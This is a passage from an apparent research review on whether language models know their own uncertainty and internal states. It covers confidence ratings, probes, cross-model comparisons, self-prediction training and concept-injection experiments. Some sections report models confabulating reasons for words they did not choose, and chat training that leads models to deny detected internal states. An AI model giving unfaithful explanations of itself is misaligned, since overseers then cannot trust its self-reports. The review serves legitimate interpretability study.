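However, the leftovers would fail to predict abstention only if the noise affected the written rating and not the later decision. If the model misjudges how likely an answer is to be correct, perhaps because "1931" looks right, the same misjudgement could affect both. The leftovers would then predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found, and the rating would still be the model's estimate of correctness, though a bad one. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can be poorly related to the truth and still count as confidence.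 The results are good evidence that ratings contain something that predicts later decisions but not correctness. They don't show whether it is a readiness to commit to an answer or a mistaken belief that the answer is likely to be correct or incorrect.

### Models that reason first

Kumaran also tested four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in its reasoning mode) on four sets of questions, some at the frontier of expert knowledge. The models had access to their written reasoning both when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to keep it. The gap for the labels was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16.

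The comparison with log-probabilities is much weaker here. Kumaran could calculate them for only seven combinations, and in four of those they predicted correctness less well than the ratings did. This is probably because a model that has finished reasoning assigns nearly all the probability to one option, however uncertain the reasoning was. Without a good separate measure of the evidence for an answer, subtracting log-probabilities from the ratings can't show much about what else the ratings measure.

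### The decision inside the model

If ratings and decisions have a common source, the later decision should be predictable from the activations where Gemma stores its rating. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model had seen any prompt about abstaining. A probe for the later decision had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a probe for correctness. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal forms after that point. Gemma 3 gave similar results after the answer (0.95 and 0.64).

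The ratings and log-probabilities together predicted Gemma 4's decisions with an AUROC of about 0.82. The model's state after it answers therefore contains more information about what it will do than its rating does.

Kumaran then used steering to test whether the part of this state specific to ratings affects the decision. The steering direction came from the difference between answers Gemma 4 had rated high and those it had rated low, minus the part shared with a similar direction for log-probabilities. When Kumaran steered towards low confidence during the second phase, Gemma 4 abstained more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because, without steering, the model abstained on only about 15% of the questions.

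The direction specific to log-probabilities also changed how often the model abstained, so this experiment doesn't show that the decision to abstain depends more on one direction than the other. Kumaran didn't run the experiment on Gemma 3, where the two directions overlapped too much to separate. The causal evidence for a signal specific to ratings therefore comes from one model.

### Signals before the answer

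*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* adds abstaining as a fifth option to four-option trivia questions. Kumaran and colleagues found that, for all four models they tested, confidence ratings and calibrated log-probabilities together predicted abstention better than either did alone. Both measures were collected beforehand, and the correlation between them was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

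They also steered Gemma 3 along a confidence direction. It abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence. Some of this effect may have been a direct push towards or away from the abstain option, because the direction came from comparing questions on which the best answer led that option by a wide margin with questions on which it led by a narrow one.

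Models don't always follow instructions about confidence thresholds literally. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, it abstained more often as the threshold rose. But their fitted model implies that when GPT-4o's calibrated confidence was 80%, it had an even chance of abstaining at a threshold of only about 46%.

In Gemma 3, activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variance in log-probabilities and 39% of the variance in ratings, and the two predictions were largely independent. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures derive from a richer state that exists before the model answers. That seems to conflict with the earlier interventions on Gemma 3, in which changing the activations just before the answer did not affect its ratings.

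The two findings are compatible. The probe results show that the earlier state predicts the rating, but not that the rating derives from it, and the interventions suggest that the state after the answer is a cause of the rating. When Gemma reread its answer in a separate conversation, it could have assessed the answer afresh and reached a similar view because the material was the same. The main interventions also used open trivia questions, not multiple-choice ones.

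### What the activations contain and the rating lacks

A rating can also leave out information about correctness that is available elsewhere in the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers. The model's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554. The AUROC was 0.701 for a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens, and 0.805 for a probe on its activations at the end of the answer.

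Cacioli connects this with Miao and Ungar's finding that activations contain one direction for calibration and another for stated confidence, and that the two are at right angles. Moving the activations along one direction doesn't change their position along the other. A model's activations could therefore encode that an answer is likely to be wrong without this affecting the number the model writes. Kumaran found that the directions for the later decision and for correctness in Gemma 4 were also almost exactly at right angles.

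Right angles between the two signals are limited evidence that they are separate, because two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The finding shows that the signals don't share a direction, but not that the model can't connect them.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether probes could detect mistakes in the middle of a calculation in Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, and made versions with a wrong result in an earlier step, for instance by adding one to the correct result or multiplying it by ten. The probes detected the corrupted step with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, and above 0.91 for kinds of error left out of their training.

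Almost none of this showed in what the models wrote. Without extended reasoning, no model hedged in any of its 258 outputs. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models used only two values, and their answers were wrong about as often with one value as with the other.

But a model can represent that a step is corrupted without representing that its final answer is wrong. The same probes did no better than chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting whether the corruption would turn a right answer into a wrong one. This estimate is rough because the models solved only 23–31% of the uncorrupted problems, which left few right answers to test.

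Goel and colleagues also had models redo the step before the one where the probe raised an alarm. This reduced the alarm rate from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve to match, so the corruption was apparently not the main cause of many wrong answers. If a model had attributed its uncertainty to a mistake in an earlier step, the mistake would have been real, but it might not have been the reason the answer was doubtful.

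### Turning the ratings down

Zhao and colleagues tried to correct overconfidence by intervening on the components they had found to inflate ratings. They compared the activations of the ten most important components when the model rated its own wrong answer and when it rated a correct answer they had substituted. They then subtracted part of the average difference whenever the model gave a rating. They measured the result with calibration error, the average distance between stated confidence and accuracy, for which 0 is perfect.

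On PopQA questions, the best setting cut the error from 0.492 to 0.111 for a Qwen model and from 0.570 to 0.020 for a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters. The error fell less on multiple-choice exam questions, from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the error on PopQA fell from 0.647 to 0.068.

These large improvements in calibration don't show that the ratings became more informative about whether an answer is correct. Overconfident ratings become better calibrated if they all fall by the right amount. Platt scaling, a standard correction that adjusts the model's ratings without using anything else about the answer, reduced the Llama model's calibration error on PopQA to 0.008.

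Zhao and colleagues also traced the components the Qwen model used to recall the answers. Only three of the ten most important for recall were also among the ten most important for the inflated ratings. A high rating can therefore depend heavily on parts of the network that contribute little to recalling the fact.

### Training the ratings

If a model has information that its ratings don't reflect, training might teach it to use that information. Cacioli preregistered a test of this. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and Cacioli trained it to give a rating based on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli planned to train only on questions where its most common answer was correct.

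That filter ruined the experiment by removing nearly all the low-confidence examples. It left 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%. After training, the AUROC of the ratings had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, in an unplanned exploratory analysis, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the target ratings shuffled among the questions had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format. But accuracy still fell, to 49.7%, and the model rated almost every answer either 5% or 95%. Answers rated 5% were correct 22.3% of the time, and answers rated 95% were correct 77.1% of the time.

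Cacioli's targets measure how many of a model's answers are correct, not how many agree, even though Cacioli calls them self-consistency. A model that gives the same wrong birth year ten times out of ten is perfectly consistent, yet this method would train it to say 5%. Eikema and colleagues' method, which needs no answer key, would train it to say "certain". Cacioli's ten-sample measure predicted correctness almost perfectly (0.999), as expected, since it is itself a count of correct answers.

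The exploratory result is therefore evidence that a small model can learn to predict its own errors on trivia without answering repeatedly, but not that the ratings came to express the model's intrinsic uncertainty. Cacioli also acknowledges that the model may have learned surface features of the questions it always gets right or always gets wrong.

### Reasons for a rating

"Records of minor players are sparse" is a reason to doubt that the goalkeeper was born in 1931. It would explain a rating of 40% if the rating measured the strength of the evidence for that year. But two answers with equally strong evidence, at least as measured by log-probabilities, can get different ratings, and the model is more likely to keep the higher-rated answer even if it is no more likely to be right. If both answers concern obscure players, the sparse records don't explain why one answer got a lower rating,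 because records are sparse for both players.

How wrong such a reason would be depends on what Kumaran's leftovers represent. If they reflect a mistaken belief about correctness, a faithful explanation would cite the evidence that misled the model, such as a year that looked familiar. If they reflect readiness to commit to an answer, a faithful explanation might be that the model tends to hold back on questions about people's lives, a habit that better records of 1950s football wouldn't change. Kumaran's models gave no reasons for their ratings, so it is unclear which kind they would have given.

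## Whether a model knows its own errors better than an observer does

A probe on a model's activations can often identify the model's errors better than its confidence ratings do. But another model that reads the same question might predict the errors just as well, because some questions, such as one about a 1950s reserve goalkeeper, look hard to anyone. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model has information about its errors that an observer lacks. Testing this requires comparing the model with an outside observer, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. Researchers have now made this comparison using models' activations, words and choices.

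### Probes on another model's activations

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared three models of similar size: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of a question, before it generated any of its answer. A self-probe uses a model's own activations to predict whether it will answer correctly. A cross-model probe makes the same prediction from a different model's activations on the same question. If Llama is the target, both probes are trained on which questions Llama got right, and they differ only in which model's activations they use.

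On three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems, the self-probes had no general advantage over the cross-model probes. On factual questions, only Gemma's self-probe beat the best cross-model probe, by about 0.02 AUROC. But Gemma's activations also usually predicted the other models' errors best, so Gemma probably represents questions better in general and has no special insight into itself.

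### How agreement hides private information

Different models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In these tests, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. Ashuach and colleagues argue that this agreement can hide private information.

Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 30. Of the other 20, A alone gets ten right and B alone gets ten right. A probe on B that perfectly predicts when B is right would also predict A's result on 80 of the 100 questions, without any information about A. Suppose a probe on A's activations picks up a noisy private signal of A's success and is correct 80% of the time in each of these groups. It also scores 80 out of 100, so the two probes look equally good. But on the 20 questions where the models differ, the probe on A predicts A's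 result correctly 16 times and the probe on B never does.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all kinds of questions but scored them only on questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. The self-probes now did better than the cross-model probes in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. They had no advantage in mathematics, where the cross-model probes were often better on one of the two problem sets.

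The paper's figure of about 5% for the factual advantage is a share of the gap between the best cross-model probe and a perfect score. In a version of the analysis that added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as a possible observer, the three original models' self-probes had an AUROC advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, and 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer.

The self-probes were also not very accurate on these questions. The largest gain was Gemma's on a trivia set, where the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.56 for the self-probe and 0.48 for the best cross-model probe. Chance is 0.5, so the self-probe was only a little better than guessing, and part of the gap exists because the other probe was slightly worse. A cross-model probe can do worse than guessing here because, as in the example with A and B, exactly one model is right, so any signal that B succeeded is evidence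 that A failed. Scoring only these questions reveals private information that agreement between the models would hide, but it also puts the observer at a disadvantage, which exaggerates the self-probe's advantage.

The factual advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it comes from each model's own retrieval of facts from memory, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect. This is plausible, since models trained on different text will have learned different birth years. But the probes were applied only to the question, so they would miss any private information that arises while a model solves a problem, and the finding about mathematics may not apply to a model that has already written out its working.

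### Correctness and the model's own judgement

A probe that predicts whether an answer is right may instead be detecting something that correlates with correctness, such as whether the model will later say the answer is right. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question, on maths or film actors, eight times. Lu took one right and one wrong answer to each question and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed each was correct. The analysis used only questions on which the model judged both answers confidently. The informative cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

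Lu then built a direction for correctness, without using the model's judgements, by subtracting the average activations at the end of wrong answers from those at the end of right ones. Lu derived the direction from one subject and tested it on the other, giving eight tests across the four models. In all eight, the direction tended to score wrong answers that the model had endorsed above right answers that it had rejected, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87. A direction that tracked correctness would have scored the right answers higher.

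Separating the model's judgement from correctness didn't produce a correctness signal that carried over to the other subject. A direction for the model's judgement, with correctness averaged out, predicted the judgement in the other subject with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The direction for correctness, with judgement averaged out, predicted correctness there with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, which is worse than chance.

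Lu chose these conflicts deliberately, so they don't show how often an ordinary probe would fail, and a more flexible probe might find a correctness signal that simple averages miss. Lu also took the activations from the end of the answer, whereas Ashuach and colleagues used the end of the question. Even so, Lu's result suggests that a self-probe could also gain its advantage by detecting whether the model is going to endorse its answer, which is private in the sense that another model might judge the answer differently. Such a probe would usually be right, because the answers a model endorses are usually correct, but it would miss the model's confident mistakes, which are the errors a user most needs to know about.

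### Training models to predict themselves

Even if a probe can find private information in a model, the model may not be able to put it into words. Binder and colleagues tested this ability by asking models about answers they would hypothetically give, such as what the second character would be or whether the answer would be an even number. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They repeated this with the roles reversed and tested both models on sets of prompts they had kept out of the training.

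| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A lack of data probably can't explain it either, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving meaningfully after 10,000 examples.

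The predictions also changed when the model's behaviour did. Binder and colleagues trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. This training also changed how it answered other prompts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour. Models' judgements of what they know seem to adapt less well, since Fu and colleagues found that these judgements often got worse after a model learned new facts.

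Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and read off the "u". Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, because an observer can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt. But simulation doesn't meet their second-order requirement, since the model only has to process its answer further. Simulation might still be enough for a model to state how uncertain it is. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could internally generate possible answers with their probabilities and convert a probability into words such as "80% confident".

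The advantage disappeared on the task closest to uncertainty, which was predicting whether hints or questions like "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answers. Llama, trained to predict its own behaviour, was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5%. The models also failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Such properties would be hard to simulate before writing the first word.

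In another negative result, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different, and to judge such claims about each other. Training improved their judgments a great deal, but the models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves. Such claims resemble stated reasons, because "I'm unsure because records are sparse" implies that the model would be surer if there were more records.

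### Observers that are nearly identical

A model might predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* with 21 open models. Some were nearly identical, such as versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

The researchers gave the models pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". They measured each model's preference as the difference between the log-probabilities it gave the two sentences, and also asked it which sentence was better. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

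A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity predicted. The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The results were similar when models chose between two words to continue a text, including texts made of random words where neither choice was correct.

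Song and colleagues point out that Binder and colleagues didn't control for similarity between models in this way. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, and those differences alone could make each a poor predictor of the other. A stronger test would train a model nearly identical to Llama to predict Llama. If that model predicted Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, the advantage would come from having nearly the same network. A developer could then get the same predictions from a copy.

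The two studies are compatible, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at it before training. Song and colleagues' questions may also have been poorly suited to revealing introspection. A model could answer "Which sentence is better English?" from what it learned from grammar books, without consulting its own probabilities, just as a person might answer from a rule they learned at school but ignore when speaking.

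### Acting on confidence

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) had models act on their uncertainty instead of asking them how sure they were. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then either answers each new, similar question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get the most right answers for the team. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

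Ackerman tested 17 models released since early 2024, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on factual and scientific questions that they had already answered in a separate test. To rule out decisions based on how hard a question looks, Ackerman controlled statistically for topic, length, answer type and, for the scientific questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

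After these controls, many models still tended to answer the questions they had got right before and pass on the ones they had got wrong. But the correlation was at most 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four versions of the questions. The decisions correlated more strongly, at up to nearly 0.5, with how widely a model had spread its probability over the options in the earlier test.

The models often relied on misleading cues instead. Several delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Almost 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation led the models to delegate questions they were relatively good at. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to do better than either member alone, and only on two sets of questions, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points. But poor delegation isn't always a sign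 of poor self-knowledge, since OpenAI's models generally tended not to delegate, even to a much better teammate.

Ackerman treats the correlation that remains after the controls as evidence of introspection, but the controls didn't include how other models had done on each question, which was the best predictor of failure in Xia and colleagues' word-naming test. If the controls missed some of what makes a question hard for every model, that general difficulty could explain part of the remaining correlation. The Delegate Game shows that models' choices depend on more than the most obvious cues, but not that this extra information is private.

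### Observers who don't know the target

The most positive claim comes from Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*. Their test suite, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. A model has to:

- predict a particular word in its own reply;
- predict what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length;
- identify which of several similar prompts led to a given reply;
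- write clues that a fresh copy of itself can use to guess a secret word.

Naphade and colleagues compared how well each model predicted its own behaviour with how well other models predicted it on average. Models generally did better on themselves (p = 0.021, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about 2% of the time). The researchers conclude that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour. But the observers had no training on the model they were predicting. GPT-4o, for example, was asked for the third word of Llama's reply without first being shown how Llama writes. A model could therefore do better on itself mainly because the observers lacked information about it.

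Naphade and colleagues also chose open-ended tasks on which models' replies differed. This stops a model from succeeding by giving the usual reply, but it makes the uninformed observer's task even harder. The table compares the observers in the studies of words and choices.

| Study | Observer | Did the observer learn about the target? | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A different model | Yes, from the same kind and amount of data | Yes for short answers, no for being swayed |
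| *Would this change your answer?* | A different model | Yes, from the same data | No |
| Song and colleagues | Twenty other models, some nearly identical | No | No, after controlling for similarity |
| Ackerman | None, only statistical controls | Not applicable | Not tested |
| Naphade and colleagues | Average of other models | No | Yes |

The first two rows are the fairest tests of privileged access, because only those observers had learned about the target. The two studies' results conflict, perhaps because a model can simulate a one-word answer more easily than the effect of changing a prompt. The second study also used much smaller models.

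### From activations to words

Ashuach and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model's activations contain private information about its errors. Their evidence points to only a small amount of such information, about facts and not mathematics. Lu's results leave open whether this information concerns the error itself or the model's assessment of its answer.

The other claim is that a model's statements draw on private information. Binder and colleagues' results support this for models trained to predict their own short answers, subject to the objection about similarity. But predicting whether an answer is right differs from predicting its second character, because correctness depends on facts outside the model. None of these studies shows that a model's statements about its uncertainty draw on the private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found.

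Their method could be adapted to test this. Researchers could ask two models, before they answer each question, how sure they are of getting it right. They could then take the questions that exactly one model gets right and adjust for one model being more confident in general. If the model that was right was usually the more confident one, the difficulty shared by both models couldn't explain the result. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models in a similar way, but they used a specially trained output rather than the models' own words.

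These questions would also be a demanding test of stated reasons. Suppose Llama correctly gives the goalkeeper's birth year and Qwen doesn't. Public records of his career are equally sparse for both models, so that alone can't explain why only Qwen is wrong. A faithful explanation from Qwen would have to mention something about Qwen, such as having learned too little about this player to give the year.

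## Whether models can report a state planted in their activations

An explanation of uncertainty is hard to check when nobody knows what made the model unsure. For other kinds of self-report, researchers can avoid this problem by planting a state in the model's activations. If they add the direction for "bread" while a model answers an unrelated question, they know what changed and can mark the model's report as right or wrong. Nisbett and Wilson similarly planted causes with their memorised word pairs. With a model, the text also stays the same, so an observer who sees only the prompt cannot tell that anything happened.

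### Concept injection

Lindsey calls this method concept injection. To make a direction for a word, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The test prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the direction to the activations at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply.

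A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the concept, and reported the detection before using the concept word. The last condition excludes cases where the model infers the answer from its own text. In one reply, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then reversed its denial.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models tested, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The standard commercial models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. A report of an injected thought was therefore good evidence of one, but a denial was only weak evidence that nothing had been injected. In one trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

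An injection might just make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answers with no, and found that injection did not increase yes answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) ran the same check on Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that yes-or-no detection is confounded in small models.

The success rate also depended on telling Claude what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept.

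### A word the model did not choose

In another experiment, Lindsey used prefilling, in which someone else writes part of the model's reply, and didn't mention injected thoughts. Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

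Lindsey then injected the direction for "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence, before the prefilled reply. Claude accepted the word as intentional more often. Injecting an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the reply did not increase acceptance. Claude's answer must therefore have depended partly on its activations from before the reply.

Those activations may not have contained an intention. The injection could have made the sentence seem connected with bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural response. Lindsey allows for many possibilities between working out the likely reply afresh and reading a stored plan.

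Claude's judgement that it had meant the word depended on its internal state, but when it accepted the word, it confabulated a reason for choosing it. In one published example, Claude confidently gave a plausible reason, while in the other it began a strange explanation and then backed away from it. People in the choice-blindness experiments likewise explained choices they hadn't made.

### How a model detects an injection

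Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500 concepts to trace how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. They found "gate" features in the later layers that push the model towards answering no. Just after the injection layer, very many "evidence carrier" features respond to the change, each more strongly to some directions than others, and together they suppress the gates. Denial is therefore the default, as with Claude's "can't answer" features.

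Resetting the gates to their normal values during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers copied the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore help cause the report, but the model can make the same report when something else turns them off.

This ability comes from training after the base model. The base version of Gemma reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been planted. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training, the ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Before that stage, the model reported detecting a thought more often when none had been planted than when one had.

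Training can also hide a model's ability to detect planted states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that controls refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that chat models learn to deny having thoughts, which suppresses correct reports as well as false ones. A low detection rate may therefore be due as much to what a model has learned to say about itself as to limits on what it can detect.

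### Changing the prompt

The prompt can have an even larger effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect it only from traces in its activations for the earlier text. When the prompt simply asked about the injection, the probability of "yes" averaged 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Adding a document explaining how a model could draw on its earlier activations, along with a summary of Lindsey's study, raised these averages to 39.9% and 0.8%.

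The evidence that the explanation itself helped is weaker. Meaningless filler text paired with a vague question about whether a concept seemed salient produced the highest accuracy of any combination, 84%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Some of the increase could also occur because injections make a model less sure of its answers in general, which could move it from "no" towards "yes" without it detecting the injection. Injections barely changed answers to easy factual questions, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest increase for the question about injection was 39.1 points.

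### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models notice an injection and then guess which concept was injected. They tested two much larger open models with 821 concepts. The table shows each model's highest rates among coherent replies.

| Model | Reported an injected thought | Named the right concept |
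|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model gave a false positive, in 30 and 50 trials respectively. But "apple" made up 74.8% of the wrong concepts Qwen named. It was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Other wrong answers also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected.

Correct names seem to arise in another way. An injected direction makes the model more likely to write the related word, so it can name the concept without having recognised it. If that is how naming works, stopping the injection before the model replies should affect naming more than detection. In Qwen, doing this barely changed detection, but the model mentioned the right concept far less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Correct names also appeared later in the reply, after 15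 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about the concept than this account might suggest. Under their best prompt, after the injection had stopped, Qwen's late layers identified "programming" from a list of nine concepts 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave lasting traces without the model recognising them as injected. A trace that makes "death" more likely would be enough for the model to choose it from a list.

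The evidence for detection is not entirely convincing either. At one of the settings where detection looked strongest, Qwen also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether the researcher had made it feel as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported thoughts injected into itself, so suggestibility probably explains some of those reports but not all.

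### Mistaking an instruction for an injection

Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's design can't show whether models detect that their activations were altered or only that something is unusual. It includes only normal trials and injection trials, so something is unusual on exactly the trials where activations were altered, and a model that detects only the unusualness would get the same score as one that detects the injection itself.

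Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition to separate the two. They left the activations unchanged and began the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept. In the two-way version of the test, models could report only an injected thought or nothing. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought on 10.9% of real injection trials, 48.5% of gaslight trials, and no normal trials. The gaslight errors are partly excusable because neither option described what had happened.

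The three-way version therefore added the option that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers to one version of this test.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Told the model it was obsessed | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After an injection, the model usually reported something unusual but was almost as likely to attribute it to the prompt as to the injection. In Singh and colleagues' main result, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. They found no combination of model and prompt that passed both the two-way and the three-way test, and conclude that success in the two-way test may reflect only sensitivity to irregularities in general.

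This shows that the usual design is inadequate, but not that models have no information about where a change came from. In the table, Llama reported an injected thought more than twice as often after a real injection as after the instruction, although the researchers had chosen the layer and strength at which it did best. In their main version, the chosen layer was layer 2 of 80. A change this early may act much like a change to the words of the prompt, which would make the two harder to tell apart. Lindsey's best results came from injections about two-thirds of the way through Claude, which outside researchers couldn't test this way.

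### Labels that the text gives away

Singh and colleagues raise a different problem with experiments that ask models to predict labels computed from their own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues developed this method in 2025. They trained a probe on a model's activations for sentences describing moral or immoral acts, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They then labelled each sentence with the probe's output. After seeing labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences, which looked like evidence that it could read its own activations.

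But the model could have done this by noticing that the labels separated moral acts from immoral ones. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the moral labels and trained a new probe on them. Its output was still computed from the model's activations but no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the most common label.

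For other labels, they trained a simple classifier on the model's initial representation of each word, before any layer had processed the words together. It predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. These controls show that the model's original success didn't require access to its activations. They do not prove that the model ignored its activations, and an arbitrary pattern may be hard to learn from examples even with full access to them.

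A similar result bears more directly on uncertainty. In a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, models predicted how strongly they held a known fact against a contradictory claim in the prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome. Singh and colleagues gave classifiers only the initial representations of the names in each claim, here "France" and "Rome". Across the whole set of claims, the classifiers matched or beat the models at this prediction. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers used something as simple as how common a name is.

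### Can noticing an anomaly count as introspection?

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. In their view, it is introspection if the model's report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on the model's own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words.

Their own test makes lucky guesses less likely. They marked ten positions in a prompt and injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. The models correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of trials with no injection. These rates are for concepts that the researchers had selected because the models located them well.

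Two controls address the objections of Singh and colleagues. Writing the concept word at one position, without an injection, rarely led models to report that position, so they weren't just picking out the word that didn't fit. Injecting random directions of the same size didn't lead models to report the position either. This counts against the rule Singh and colleagues imagined, which responds only to the size of the activations.

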